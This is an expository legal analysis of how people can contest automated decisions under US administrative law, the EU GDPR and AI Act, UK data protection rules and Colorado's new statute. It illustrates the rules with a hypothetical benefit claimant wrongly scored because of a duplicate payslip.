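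He finds legal support in the Australian case *Tickner v Chapman*. Aboriginal women had objected to a development on land they considered sacred. The minister had to consider the representations made to him, but he relied on a summary instead of considering key ones himself. The court held that he could get help understanding them but had to apply his own mind to them, not simply adopt someone else's assessment. On this view, relying on a model's summary would be no better than relying on an assistant's. However, the court was interpreting a statute that gave the task to the minister personally, so the ruling does not establish that every benefit officer has the same duty.

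Pasquale makes an exception for simple decisions with low stakes, such as a fishing licence or a ticket for a driver filmed running a red light, as long as people can appeal to a human. He also admits it is hard to tell afterwards whether an official thought about a case or just signed off on it.

*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo 2026) bases its reply on that difficulty. A model's explanation may not reflect the real grounds for a decision, but a person's may not either, and courts have trouble determining what officials were thinking. Volpe's testimony about Overton Park shows that the problem is older than AI. Caputo would check a model's explanation by comparing its citations with the record and testing its claims against the system's behaviour in similar cases.

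This is a good reason not to assume that reasons are reliable simply because a human wrote them, but the two situations still differ. A court could question Volpe, who had made the decision. The model that wrote the benefit letter had no part in the decision, so questioning it would be pointless, and running it again would show only what it writes when told to defend a refusal. A court should treat such a letter as an argument for the decision, not as evidence of how the agency made it.

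Whether the writer could still have changed the outcome matters most. An official who has to justify a refusal that the software has already made final is also rationalising. But if the official can restart the payment when they can't think of a good reason to stop it, having to write one may well prevent mistakes. Caputo also suggests requiring officials to write an affirmative justification in the highest-stakes cases, and monitoring how often they overrule the system. An official who never overrules it may not be reviewing its decisions.

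### A dossier for the system

Caputo doubts that better explanations will be enough, because an agency can give a convincing explanation of a system that works badly. He proposes that American agencies add a "Model and System Dossier" to the administrative record whenever they adopt an AI system they will rely on to make rules or decide cases. The dossier would be more detailed for systems with more serious effects. The table lists its main parts, with invented entries for the benefit software.

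| Part of the dossier | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| Identity and role | Version 3.2; a score above 0.70 stops payment without human review |
| Data | Trained on five years of past cases; income data comes from the tax authority |
| Performance | Error rates overall, and for claimants with several employers |
| Stress tests | Results with missing, late and repeated payslips |
| Monitoring | Staff investigate if the number of stopped benefits rises by a tenth in a month |
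| Explanations available | How much each input added to a score, and the known limits of that figure |
| Changes | Payslip-loading program rewritten in February |
| Responsibility | The head of payments approves every update |
| Supplier's terms | Auditors may inspect the code but not publish it |

The dossier describes the system and does not include the claimant's payslips, so she would still need the record of her own case to find the duplicate. But the dossier's entries on stress tests and changes could help her adviser guess where the duplicate came from, and help an investigator look for other claimants with the same problem. Without a dossier, each claimant's lawyer might have to pay an expert to gather the same information again.

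The dossier would also show when a software update had changed a rule in practice. If version 3.3 kept the 0.70 threshold but stopped 9% of benefits instead of 6%, many more people would lose their income under the same written rule. Caputo would require an agency to give notice, update the dossier and explain the expected effects whenever an update materially changed outcomes, the factors behind them or the groups affected. A change to the system's basic design might also call for closer scrutiny. Minor updates would only need an entry in the change log.

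In return, judges would presume that the technical parts of an agency's decisions were reasonable if the agency had documented, tested and monitored its system and an independent auditor had confirmed that the system met the required standards. A challenger could rebut the presumption only by identifying a specific flaw. Internal audit units, government watchdogs and a central office for the riskiest systems would share the auditing. Courts could then check that proper testing had taken place without having to understand the mathematics.

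This arrangement works better for reviewing whole systems than individual cases. A system that is right 98% of the time might deserve to pass its audit, but the presumption would then count against the 2% of people it gets wrong. They could overcome it only with evidence about their own cases, which the dossier does not contain. An agency should therefore benefit from the presumption only if it also gives each person the record of their own decision.

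Caputo is also cautious about remedies, because setting aside every decision made with a faulty system could leave millions of people without a settled decision, including many whom the fault never affected. He suggests that courts may often do better to send the matter back to the agency and leave existing decisions in force while it corrects the fault. He accepts that a court may have to set them aside if the system has systematically refused eligible people. If the decisions stay in force, anyone whose benefit had stopped because of an isolated error would go unpaid until the agency reached their case.

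## What data protection and AI law in the EU and UK require

If a ride-hailing company blocks a driver's account, the driver will usually have to rely on data protection law to challenge the decision, because administrative law binds only public bodies. In the EU and the UK, the data protection rules on automated decisions mainly entitle people to an explanation and a review of the decision. The EU's AI Act, which regulates AI systems according to their risk, mainly requires logs. Neither imposes a general duty to reverse a wrong decision.

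### What Article 22 restricts

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Stopping a benefit has a legal effect, and blocking a driver's account has a similarly significant one because it cuts off income. Choosing which advertisement somebody sees generally has no such effect, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026), an article in the marketing trade press. The restriction applies to scoring when a score has serious consequences and nobody has meaningfully considered the case, but the GDPR doesn't forbid scoring itself.

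The EU's Court of Justice reads the article as a prohibition, although its wording, a right "not to be subject to" such decisions, could suggest that people have to object first. An organisation that takes such a decision when no exception applies therefore breaks the law even if nobody complains. This protects people who never learn that software decided their case.

The safeguards depend on which of the three exceptions the organisation relies on. If it relies on a contract or on explicit consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. If it relies on a law that authorises the decision, that law sets the safeguards. Article 22 requires them to be suitable but doesn't list them. A benefit agency would normally rely on a law, so the claimant with the 0.71 score might have fewer guaranteed rights than someone refused by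 an online lender.

The rules are stricter for health, ethnicity and other sensitive data. An organisation can base a solely automated decision on such data only with explicit consent or for reasons of substantial public interest.

The three rights are useful mainly in combination. If the claimant can send in her payslips but nobody reads them, the decision won't change, and a reviewer who looks only at the 0.71 score will confirm it. In 2025 the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), consulted on what human intervention should involve. According to PPC Land, its draft would require reviewers to have real authority to overrule the software and to use that authority when warranted. In research the AP published in April 2026, nearly two in five Dutch residents were unaware of the right to human intervention.

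### An explanation and a copy of the data

Article 15 lets people demand a copy of the personal data an organisation holds about them. For decisions covered by Article 22, it also entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the likely consequences. The organisation normally has a month to answer. Article 13 requires it to give similar information about the logic when it collects the data.

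The copy may be more useful to the benefit claimant than the explanation. It should show both payslip entries, and Article 16 would entitle her to have inaccurate data corrected. But Article 16 does not cover decisions, so the agency could delete the duplicate without restoring her benefit.

None of these articles requires the agency to keep a record from which an outsider could reconstruct the decision. Organisations must be able to demonstrate that they comply with the GDPR, which is a good reason to keep one, but the regulation's preamble discourages them from keeping personal data solely to answer possible requests. If the tax authority's correction had overwritten the duplicate payslip in April, the agency could truthfully answer a request in May without the claimant learning about the duplicate. The agency could justify keeping an unchanged copy for another purpose, such as handling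 an appeal, but Article 15 doesn't oblige it to.

### When a score is already a decision

Many organisations buy scores from other companies, which used to leave a gap in the law. In *OQ v. Land Hessen* (2023), usually called *SCHUFA* after the German credit agency involved, a bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. In an introductory note to the judgment, Noguera explains that such scores are probability values that predict whether someone will be able to pay in future. SCHUFA told the woman her score and roughly how it calculated scores, but refused to disclose the factors and their weights because it considered them a trade secret. It also argued that it had made no decision, because the bank had refused the loan.

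If the Court of Justice had accepted this, the bank would have owed the woman an explanation that it couldn't give, while SCHUFA would have had the information but no duty to share it. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was poor. The Court of Justice left it to that court to decide whether German law authorised the scoring.

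The ruling makes it harder to avoid Article 22 by putting a person at the end of the process. If an officer stops benefits whenever a score exceeds 0.70, the score may itself count as the decision, even if the officer signs the letter. But someone has to show how much weight the score carried. As in the Houston and Wisconsin cases, that may require internal documents that a claimant is unlikely to have, such as statistics on how often officers depart from the score.

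### Explaining a score without publishing the formula

The Court of Justice gave its fullest account of the right to an explanation in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). *European Court rules that a data subject is entitled to an explanation* (2025), a summary by Malta's data protection regulator (IDPC), describes how an Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of her credit standing. The phone company had relied on an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet, which would not adequately explain it.

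The Court held that the agency had to explain the procedure and principles it had "actually applied" to her data to reach the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because an ordinary person could not understand them. Explaining how far different data would have changed the result might be enough. The purpose of the explanation, as IDPC notes, is to let the person understand and challenge the decision.

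In the benefit case, the agency might write that a lower recorded income would have brought the score below 0.70. The claimant would then check that figure, and with a copy of her data she could find the duplicate. This explanation would help her more than the source code, but it would be much less useful if the mistake were in the software. If the scoring rule accidentally doubled the weight of every payslip, the agency could accurately explain what a lower income would have done, and she would still have no way to tell that the weight was wrong.

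The words "actually applied" should also rule out a letter that a language model writes to justify a result it had no part in producing. But the claimant can't tell from the letter whether its explanation is true, and her right to a true explanation doesn't include a right to the means of verifying it.

Dun & Bradstreet argued that its method was a trade secret. The Court held that a company can't refuse an explanation merely by claiming a trade secret. The company must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had generally excluded access that would endanger a business secret, but the Court ruled that a country can't decide the matter in advance.

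This is a better result for the person affected than the Houston remedy, because at least one outsider sees the secret material. In Houston, SAS kept its code secret and the teachers never learned whether their scores were right. But the outsider's task here is to decide what to disclose, and the ruling doesn't require a regulator to re-run the score and check whether the result is the same.

### The courts since then

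National authorities have applied these rulings mainly to credit checks. A German administrative court ordered SCHUFA in November 2025 to explain individual score calculations, and in August 2026 a Berlin court upheld an order against a solar company that ran automated credit checks before visiting customers' homes, according to PPC Land. Other disputes are heading to the EU Court of Justice. *Scope of GDPR curbs on automated credit scoring* (Westphal, 2025) reported that an Austrian case would test how far Article 22 applies to online retailers that use automated risk scores.

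In March 2026 the Court of Justice also considered misuse of the right of access, in *Brillen Rottler*, a case about compensation after an access request. According to the Court's press release (Court of Justice of the EU, 2026), claimants must show that they actually suffered damage, and they can't recover anything if their own conduct was the determining cause. The European Commission has proposed going further, by letting an organisation refuse a request, or charge for it, if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the person is abusing the right for purposes other than data protection. *Brillen Rottler*, a commentary by the law firm Arthur Cox, contrasts this lower burden of proof with the Court's decision.

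The proposal could affect people with honest grievances. Someone who wants a benefit restored or an account reopened is arguably using the right of access for a purpose other than data protection, and outside the public sector an access request may be the only way to see any record. A June 2026 draft from the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, appears to require the organisation to demonstrate an abusive intention, which would be much safer for these people.

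### The Uber fine

The AP fined Uber €824,990,000, the largest penalty so far for automated decisions, in a decision dated 17 August 2026 and announced on 21 August. *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, a Reuters report by Sterling, called it the second-largest fine yet under the GDPR.

The case began in 2020, when the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights organisation, complained to the French regulator on behalf of Uber drivers, who eventually numbered 171. The Dutch authority took over because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands. It investigated events between 2018 and 2022.

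During that period, Uber's software monitored how drivers behaved and how customers rated them. It temporarily blocked drivers' accounts when it flagged suspected fraud, such as taking detours to increase the fare or accepting trips they did not mean to complete. Low customer ratings could also lead to a temporary block or, if they persisted, a permanent one. *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement by the French regulator CNIL, reports that the AP found a "complete absence of human intervention" in these decisions. Drivers could not earn money through Uber while their accounts were blocked.

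The AP found that Uber had broken the prohibition in Article 22 and had told drivers less about the automated decisions than Article 13 requires. Uber has since stopped both violations, according to *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, a summary by the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators.

Uber has appealed, and no court had given a final ruling when the Board published its summary in October. The company told Reuters that it strongly disagreed with the decision and considered the fine disproportionate. It said that its policies include human review and let drivers dispute suspensions, that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, and that it had never automated a permanent deactivation. It also said few drivers were affected and it had deactivated 126 in Europe for low ratings in 2021.

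The dispute over permanent blocks is factual, so a record of each decision should settle it. If a member of staff reviewed those 126 accounts, there should be a record of who did so, when, and what they looked at. The figure covers only one year and one reason for deactivation, so it is little help in estimating how many drivers Uber temporarily blocked for suspected fraud.

Uber's argument that drivers could dispute suspensions is weaker. The AP's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said that a human should have looked at these decisions first. If no exception applied, a chance to complain afterwards would not have made the automated decision lawful, though it might have shortened the time a wrongly blocked driver went without income.

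The size of the fine reflects Uber's turnover more than the drivers' losses. The maximum fine is 4% of worldwide annual turnover. PPC Land puts that maximum at about €1.78 billion for Uber, and the actual fine is a little under half of it. In their announcements, the regulators do not mention reopening any account or paying any driver. PersonalData.io, a Swiss group that helped the drivers get their data, is preparing a class action for compensation.

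### The UK's new rules

The UK has replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which generally let an organisation take a significant decision by software alone as long as it provides safeguards. In the EU, the organisation first needs one of the three exceptions.

Under Article 22A, anyone assessing whether human involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision relied on profiling. Article 22B keeps a prohibition for sensitive data, with exceptions for explicit consent and, where there is a substantial public interest, for some contracts and legal powers. An agency would need to meet one of those conditions to score disability claimants on their medical records, but not to score them on earnings alone.

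Article 22C contains the four safeguards: information, a chance to make representations, human intervention and a way to contest the outcome. They cover decisions taken under statutory powers as well as those involving contracts, so in this respect UK benefit claimants have a clearer list of rights than Article 22 of the GDPR gives claimants in the EU. Article 22D lets ministers make regulations on what counts as meaningful human involvement and what the safeguards must include.

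None of the four safeguards applies if a person was meaningfully involved in the decision. Suppose an officer spends ten minutes on the claimant's file, sees the 0.71 score and an income figure that looks too high, and stops the benefit. The officer has made the same mistake as the software, because the duplicate payslip also inflated the income figure. The claimant has no right under Article 22C to learn about the decision or contest it. She can still ask for a copy of her data, and because the agency is a public body, she can challenge the decision under administrative law, including the duty of reasonable inquiry from *Tameside*. A job applicant whom a company rejected in the same way would have fewer options.

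There is a reasonable case for limiting safeguards to decisions made without meaningful human involvement. The safeguards exist partly because no person has thought about the case, and it would be odd to demand human intervention in a decision a human has already made. But the need for an explanation and a route to correction depends on whether the decision could be wrong, and officers who rely on wrong data make wrong decisions. The limit also gives an organisation a reason to describe its staff's involvement as meaningful, and the person affected can rarely see whether it was.

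The *SCHUFA* ruling reduces this problem in the EU, since a score can count as the decision when a person relies heavily on it. British courts may take the ruling into account, but it doesn't bind them, because the Court of Justice issued it after the UK left the EU.

### Logs and explanations under the AI Act

The AI Act comes closer to requiring a record. It applies its strictest duties to "high-risk" systems, which include those that public authorities use to decide who receives essential benefits, those that assess creditworthiness, and those that companies use to manage or dismiss workers. Its definition of AI excludes software that only follows rules written by people, so the Act would probably cover a risk score learned from past cases but not a simple income threshold.

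Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires developers to build high-risk systems that automatically log events throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks, monitor the system after its sale and check how it is operating. The article specifies the contents in detail only for remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition in public places. Those logs must include the time of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. There is no such list for benefit systems, so an agency might log the score and the time but not the payslip entries. That log would help an engineer monitor the system but would not help the claimant find the duplicate.

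Article 19 of the EU AI Act requires the developer to keep the logs it controls, and Article 26 requires the same of the organisation using the system. Both must keep them for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Six months may be enough for a claimant who appeals promptly, but it is too short for a fault discovered only after years of complaints. An agency that took the system's purpose seriously would keep the logs at least until the deadline for appeals had passed.

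Article 26 also requires organisations to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to tell people when a high-risk system makes or helps to make decisions about them. This notice matters because people who don't know about the system are unlikely to ask for an explanation.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives a person the right to an explanation if an organisation based a decision on the output of most kinds of high-risk system, the decision significantly affects them, and they consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must clearly explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 covers decisions in which a human took part. An EU claimant could therefore ask how the score affected the result even if an officer had spent ten minutes reading the file.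 However, Article 86 does not include a right to have the decision reconsidered.

The meaning of Article 86 of the AI Act is still uncertain. In *Yettel Bulgaria*, a phone company sued a customer over unpaid bills, and he argued that the company's automatic calculation of fees came under Article 86. Inside Global Tech's *CJEU Receives Questions on the AI Act Relating to Automated Decision-Making* (2025) reports that a Sofia court sent the Court of Justice 17 questions in November 2024. One, published in EUR-Lex's *Case C-806/24, YETTEL BULGARIA* (2025), is whether a consumer is entitled to know which elements and parameters produced an automated invoice. A second Bulgarian reference, which EU Law Radar reproduces, includes the question of whether it is enough that an expert verified the result using their own skill and experience. If it is, the person affected would get an expert's assurance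 instead of an explanation. The Court of Justice does not appear to have answered either court yet.

People may not be able to rely on these provisions for some time. The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed them until 2 December 2027 for benefit, credit and employment systems, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery. EU legislators had separated the changes to the AI Act from a wider package so that they could move the deadline in time (Addleshaw Goddard, 2026). Member states' representatives confirmed a compromise with the European Parliament on 13 May, according to Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes*.

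It is less clear whether Article 86 is postponed, because it belongs to a separate chapter on remedies. But it applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk have also been postponed, so in practice people will probably have to wait for it too.

### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

Article 22 itself has not changed, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed turning its right not to be subject to automated decisions into a list of conditions under which organisations may make such decisions. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the list would replace a prohibition that has limited exceptions.

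The more practical change concerns the contract exception. An organisation relying on it must currently show that the automated decision is necessary, and a critic can object that a person could have made it. The proposal would rule out that objection. A company in Uber's position could argue that it needed automated blocking to carry out its contracts with drivers, even though staff could have reviewed each case. It would still have to let drivers obtain human intervention and contest the decision afterwards.

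The Council has resisted part of this. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed an early compromise that appeared to leave the structure of Article 22 unchanged. Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR* reported that by May the draft preamble again described a right not to be subject to automated processing except under certain conditions. But the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), a draft from 22 June, appears to keep the looser reading of necessity. Under its preamble, the fact that a human could take the decision does not prevent an organisation from automating it.

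The Council agreed its position on 21 October 2026, with Germany, Austria and Estonia voting against. Parliament expects to settle its own in February 2027, and negotiations can begin only after that (Rudl, 2026, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*). If the looser reading becomes law, organisations will be able to automate more decisions without human review beforehand, and people will rely more on the right to contest them afterwards.

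### Does a right to contest require an answer?

Article 22 doesn't specify what must happen after someone contests a decision. It sets no standard for the review and doesn't require an independent reviewer. The right may therefore appear to have no practical effect, because an organisation could file the objection and leave the decision unchanged.

Article 12 of the GDPR requires an organisation to report what it has done about a request under Articles 15 to 22 within a month, or within three months in difficult cases. If it does nothing, it must give its reasons within a month and tell the person how to complain to a regulator or go to court. A regulator can order it to comply with the request. Together with the right to human intervention, these rules mean that somebody with the power to change the decision should consider the challenge, and that the person should get an answer.

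The right to contest entitles a person to a response from the organisation that made the decision, but the organisation doesn't have to agree with the challenge, and the person has no right to a fresh decision by anyone else. If a reviewer at a lender looks at an accurate file and confirms a harsh refusal, the lender has probably complied with Article 22, and neither a regulator nor a court has a general power under the GDPR to grant the loan.

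Some EU laws impose stronger duties to reconsider decisions. The directive on platform work, which member states had to put into national law by 2 December 2026, requires a human to take any decision to suspend or close a worker's account. The worker can request a review, and the platform must send a reasoned written reply within two weeks. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or, when that is impossible, pay compensation. A blocked driver could do much more with these rights than with a bare right to contest the decision. The Digital Services Act, under which platforms' statements of reasons were often uninformative, likewise requires online platforms to reverse a restriction when a user's complaint shows that it was unjustified.

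The UK has moved in the other direction. Section 14 of its Data Protection Act 2018 covered solely automated decisions authorised by law, which would have included the benefit claimant's. She could have asked the agency to reconsider or to take a new decision with human involvement. The agency would have had to consider her request and any relevant information she supplied, comply with the request, and write to her with the outcome, normally within a month. The 2025 Act removed that section. Article 22C covers more decisions, but it only requires the agency to "enable" her to contest the decision and sets no deadline of its own.

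The wording of a right therefore affects what a person can insist on. A duty to answer stops an organisation from ignoring a challenge, and a duty to reconsider gives a reviewer a reason to look at the payslips. Only a duty to correct the decision gets the benefit restarted, and the general data protection and AI provisions do not impose that duty.

| Provision | Record | Second look | Reversal |
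|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 15 | No express duty to keep one; the person gets an explanation and a copy of the data held | No | No |
| GDPR Article 16 | No | At the data only | Corrects the data, not the decision |
| GDPR Article 22 | No | Yes, by the organisation itself, under the contract and consent exceptions; otherwise it depends on the authorising law | Possible, but not required |
| UK Article 22C | No express duty to keep one; the person gets information about the decision | Yes, by the organisation itself, if no human was meaningfully involved | Possible, but not required |
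| AI Act Articles 12, 19 and 26 | Yes, logs kept for at least six months; postponed to December 2027 or August 2028 | No | No |
| AI Act Article 86 | No express duty to keep one; the person gets an explanation | No | No |
| Platform work directive | Written reasons for suspending or closing an account | Yes, with a reply within two weeks | Yes, if the decision infringed the worker's rights; compensation if correction is impossible |

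## What makes a route of reconsideration enforceable

Suppose the benefit claimant has found the duplicate payslip and wants her money back. Whether a right to contest the decision helps her depends on when she learns of the decision, who reviews it, what evidence the reviewer has, and what the agency must do if she wins. A problem with any one of these can make the right useless.

### Getting a review started

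If an agency stops a claimant's payment without notice, she may find out only when her rent payment fails, after part of her time to appeal has passed. The federal laws establishing many US programmes set specific notice and hearing procedures, according to Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine*. A useful notice includes instructions on where to appeal and a statement that software produced the result, since the claimant might not otherwise think to ask what data the software used.

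She also needs *standing*, the legal right to start the procedure. She would lack it under the UK's Article 22C if an officer had been meaningfully involved in the decision. Where scores depend on one another, as in Houston, an error in one person's file may harm someone else. A route open only to people with mistakes in their own data would exclude the person harmed.

Time limits need to bind the decision-maker as well as the person disputing the decision. In the UK, someone who disputes a benefit decision usually has a month to ask the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) for a *mandatory reconsideration*. They can't appeal to a tribunal until the department has answered, and it has no statutory deadline for doing so. In *Connor* (2020), the High Court found this arrangement unlawful for some people claiming a sickness benefit, who could receive payments during an appeal but not while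 they waited for the reconsideration.

That case also shows why it matters whether a decision takes effect during the review. If a tribunal needs seven months to restore the claimant's benefit, the arrears won't undo an eviction. Suspending every disputed decision would be expensive, because an agency may never recover what it pays to people who lose their reviews. Suspension is most justified when the decision takes away money for food or housing, and least justified when late payment would fully repair the harm.

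### What the reviewer needs

To overturn a decision, a reviewer who works for the official who made it has to tell their boss that he or she was wrong. An independent reviewer doesn't face that pressure, but still can't find an error such as a duplicate payslip without the record of the decision.

The reviewer may also need to know what was happening outside the software. *Contestable Black Boxes* (Aler Tubella, Theodorou and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of Lufthansa, whose pricing software raised fares by up to 30% after its competitor Air Berlin went bankrupt. Germany's competition authority cleared the airline, which showed that its cheaper seats had sold out and that each price band was comparable to previous years'. Nobody could have checked this from the pricing formula alone. The paper therefore recommends that organisations record the state of the world at the time of the decision,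 along with the inputs and the software version. It also recommends translating the relevant law into precise conditions beforehand, so that a reviewer can test a disputed decision against them. That should work well for an income limit, but less well for a rule that requires an official to be reasonable.

The burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence is incomplete. The claimant can prove what she earned, but only the agency can show how its software loaded her payslips. If she has to prove both, the agency benefits when it loses a log. A fairer rule would require her to show that something may be wrong, and then require the agency to justify its decision.

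The reviewer also needs the power to replace the decision, since sending it back to the same software may produce 0.71 again. The claimant, in turn, needs a legal ground on which to win. Stewart describes this as a second gate that challengers face after obtaining the evidence, and the cases against online platforms failed at this gate.

The agency also has to obey a ruling, which agencies don't always do, and the ruling has to reach everyone who acted on the original decision. If the agency had told a housing office that the claimant was no longer eligible, the office may still treat her as ineligible after she wins. Article 19 of the GDPR generally requires an organisation that corrects personal data to notify everyone to whom it disclosed the data, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. But Article 19 doesn't require the housing office to reverse its own decision.

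### Five routes compared

The usual routes provide different combinations of these parts.

| Route | Reviewer | Can the reviewer replace the decision? | Must the organisation obey? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal reconsideration | The organisation's own staff | Yes | There is no outside ruling to obey |
| Tribunal merits review | An independent tribunal | Usually | Yes |
| Judicial review | A court | Rarely | Yes, but it may lawfully reach the same result again |
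| Complaint to a data protection regulator | The regulator | No, but it can order the organisation to comply with the law | Yes, subject to appeal |
| Platform dispute body | A certified private body | It can rule on what the platform should do | No |

Only tribunal merits review normally meets the full definition of an enforceable route. Judicial review in England falls short partly because the claimant needs the court's permission to proceed. However, a tribunal exists only where a statute has created it, and it can be slow.

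Complaining to a regulator costs little, and the regulator can demand documents the person could never obtain. But the regulator decides what to do about a violation. The EU's Court of Justice held in *Land Hessen* (2024) that a data protection authority does not have to use its corrective powers every time it finds one. Regulators can also take years. The Uber drivers complained in 2020, and the fine came in 2026.

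The Digital Services Act gives users of online platforms two routes besides going to court. The platform must run a free internal complaints system and can't leave decisions on complaints entirely to software. Users can also go to a certified dispute body at little or no cost, but its rulings aren't binding. The Act relies on publicity instead, requiring platforms to report how many disputes went to these bodies, how they ended and how often the platform carried out the ruling. This may work on a large company that cares about its reputation with regulators, but a user whose shop depends on a blocked account can't force the platform to restore it.

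### Rules, standards and substance

The law professors Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban classify rights to contest along two axes. The first runs from precise rules to open standards, and the second from rights that concern only procedure to rights that also determine when the person contesting should win. They illustrate the resulting four types with existing laws.

| | Precise rule | Open standard |
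|---|---|---|
| **Mainly procedure** | US copyright law: a website that removed material after a copyright complaint generally restores it 10 to 14 business days after a valid objection, unless the complainant sues | GDPR Article 22: the organisation must let people contest a decision, but the article doesn't specify how |
| **Procedure and substance** | US credit card law: the card company must investigate listed types of billing error by a deadline and correct those it finds | The EU's "right to be forgotten": a search engine weighs a person's privacy against the public's interest in the information |

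The credit card law has several features that other routes lack. The customer has 60 days to object in writing and can withhold the disputed amount during the investigation. The company must finish within two billing cycles, and if it ignores the procedure, it forfeits up to $50 of the disputed amount even if the bill was correct.

Such a rule would help the benefit claimant, because counting a payslip twice is an error that a legislature could foresee and list. It would be less useful to someone who complains that officials should have made an exception. Those cases need a standard, but a standard leaves more to the reviewer's judgment, which is a problem when the reviewer works for the organisation that made the decision. Precise duties therefore matter most in internal reconsideration, and open standards are safer when an independent tribunal applies them.

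### Colorado's right to human review

Colorado will soon test how much a right to internal review can achieve. The state's *Senate Bill 26-189* applies to decisions about jobs, housing, credit, insurance, health care, education and essential public services. The governor signed it on 14 May 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by the AI company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

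Unlike the UK's safeguards, the law covers decisions in which a person took part, if the software's output "materially" influenced the result. The organisation must tell people about an adverse outcome within 30 days, describe the software's role in plain language and explain their rights. They can then ask it to correct inaccurate data and, "to the extent commercially reasonable", to have a human reconsider the decision.

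The law defines that review more fully than Article 22 does. The reviewer must be trained, have authority to override the decision, consider the available primary evidence and not simply default to the software's output. They must also have enough information to understand the main factors behind that output. A reviewer who confirmed a 0.71 score without opening the payslips would not meet the requirement to consider primary evidence.

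The law has gaps, though. It exempts some fraud-prevention technology, so an agency that described its risk score as a fraud control might not be covered. Organisations must keep records for three years, but only those reasonably necessary to demonstrate compliance. The law lists software versions and change logs as examples, but doesn't expressly require organisations to keep the inputs to an individual decision.

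Enforcement is weaker still. Only the attorney general can enforce these rights, and the law gives individuals no new right to sue. A person whose reviewer ignored her payslips can complain to the attorney general but can't make anyone look at them. Until 2030, the attorney general must generally give an organisation 60 days to fix a violation that can be fixed, unless it was knowing or repeated. For the 2026–27 financial year, the Colorado General Assembly gave the state's law department $46,190 to implement the law, assuming the work would need 0.4 of a full-time post.

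The attorney general's draft rules would fill some of the gaps. The law firm Seyfarth explains that, under the August 2026 version, the reviewer would be, where feasible, independent of the original decision-maker, not that person's subordinate, and able to work without the software's help. Another law firm, Ogletree Deakins, reports that employers would have to suspend an adverse outcome, where possible, while they corrected inaccurate data. MultiState's *Colorado Releases Draft Regulations for AI Law and Chatbot Safety Act* adds that the draft creates a presumption in favour of review when a decision causes a severe and irreversible denial of basic human needs.

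Business groups object to much of this. SIFMA (2026), a trade association for the securities industry, argues that a reviewer's competence and authority matter more than organisational separation, and that the attorney general has no power to require suspensions. The argument about competence has some force, because an independent reviewer who doesn't understand the case is of little use. But even a competent reviewer would have to contradict a superior to reverse a decision if they worked under the person who made it.

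The Automated Decision-Making Technology Act requires a trained reviewer who has authority to override the decision, considers primary evidence and does not default to the system's output. *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), written for the US Chamber of Commerce, understates the law by saying it requires only the training and authority.

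Crenshaw has a better argument against a presumption in the October draft. The draft would presume that the software's output influenced a decision if the decision-maker saw the output and the decision matched it. Crenshaw points out that a careful official may reach the same answer independently. The presumption is still defensible because the organisation can rebut it with evidence of how the official worked, which the person affected does not have. It also addresses the difficulty in *SCHUFA* and *Loomis*, where a great deal depended on the weight given to a score.

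The October draft also requires an organisation that doesn't hold the relevant data to list, within fifteen days, every third party that does, with instructions for exercising rights against each. Crenshaw considers this unworkable for companies with many suppliers and would limit the list to direct suppliers of the data. In the benefit case, the list would then name the tax authority but not the payroll company that gave it the data.

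California's rules, which start on the same day, go further by generally requiring a business to let people opt out of the automated decision or appeal to a human who can overturn it (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). But the rules apply only when software substantially replaces human decision-making, and they don't cover public benefits.

### Do human reviewers correct the software?

All these laws rely on a person with authority to overrule the software to do so when it is wrong, but the evidence that people do this is mixed.

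Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Some suggestions were deliberately wrong. Even the most experienced radiologists classified only about 46% of the images correctly when the suggestion was wrong, compared with about 82% when it was right. Among the least experienced, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% when the suggestion was wrong.

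Officials have done better in other settings. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who decided which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. A fault had caused their software to display some incorrect risk scores. The staff were less likely to follow the incorrect scores than the correct ones, even though nobody had told them about the fault. They could see other information about the families, which probably helped them recognise incorrect scores.

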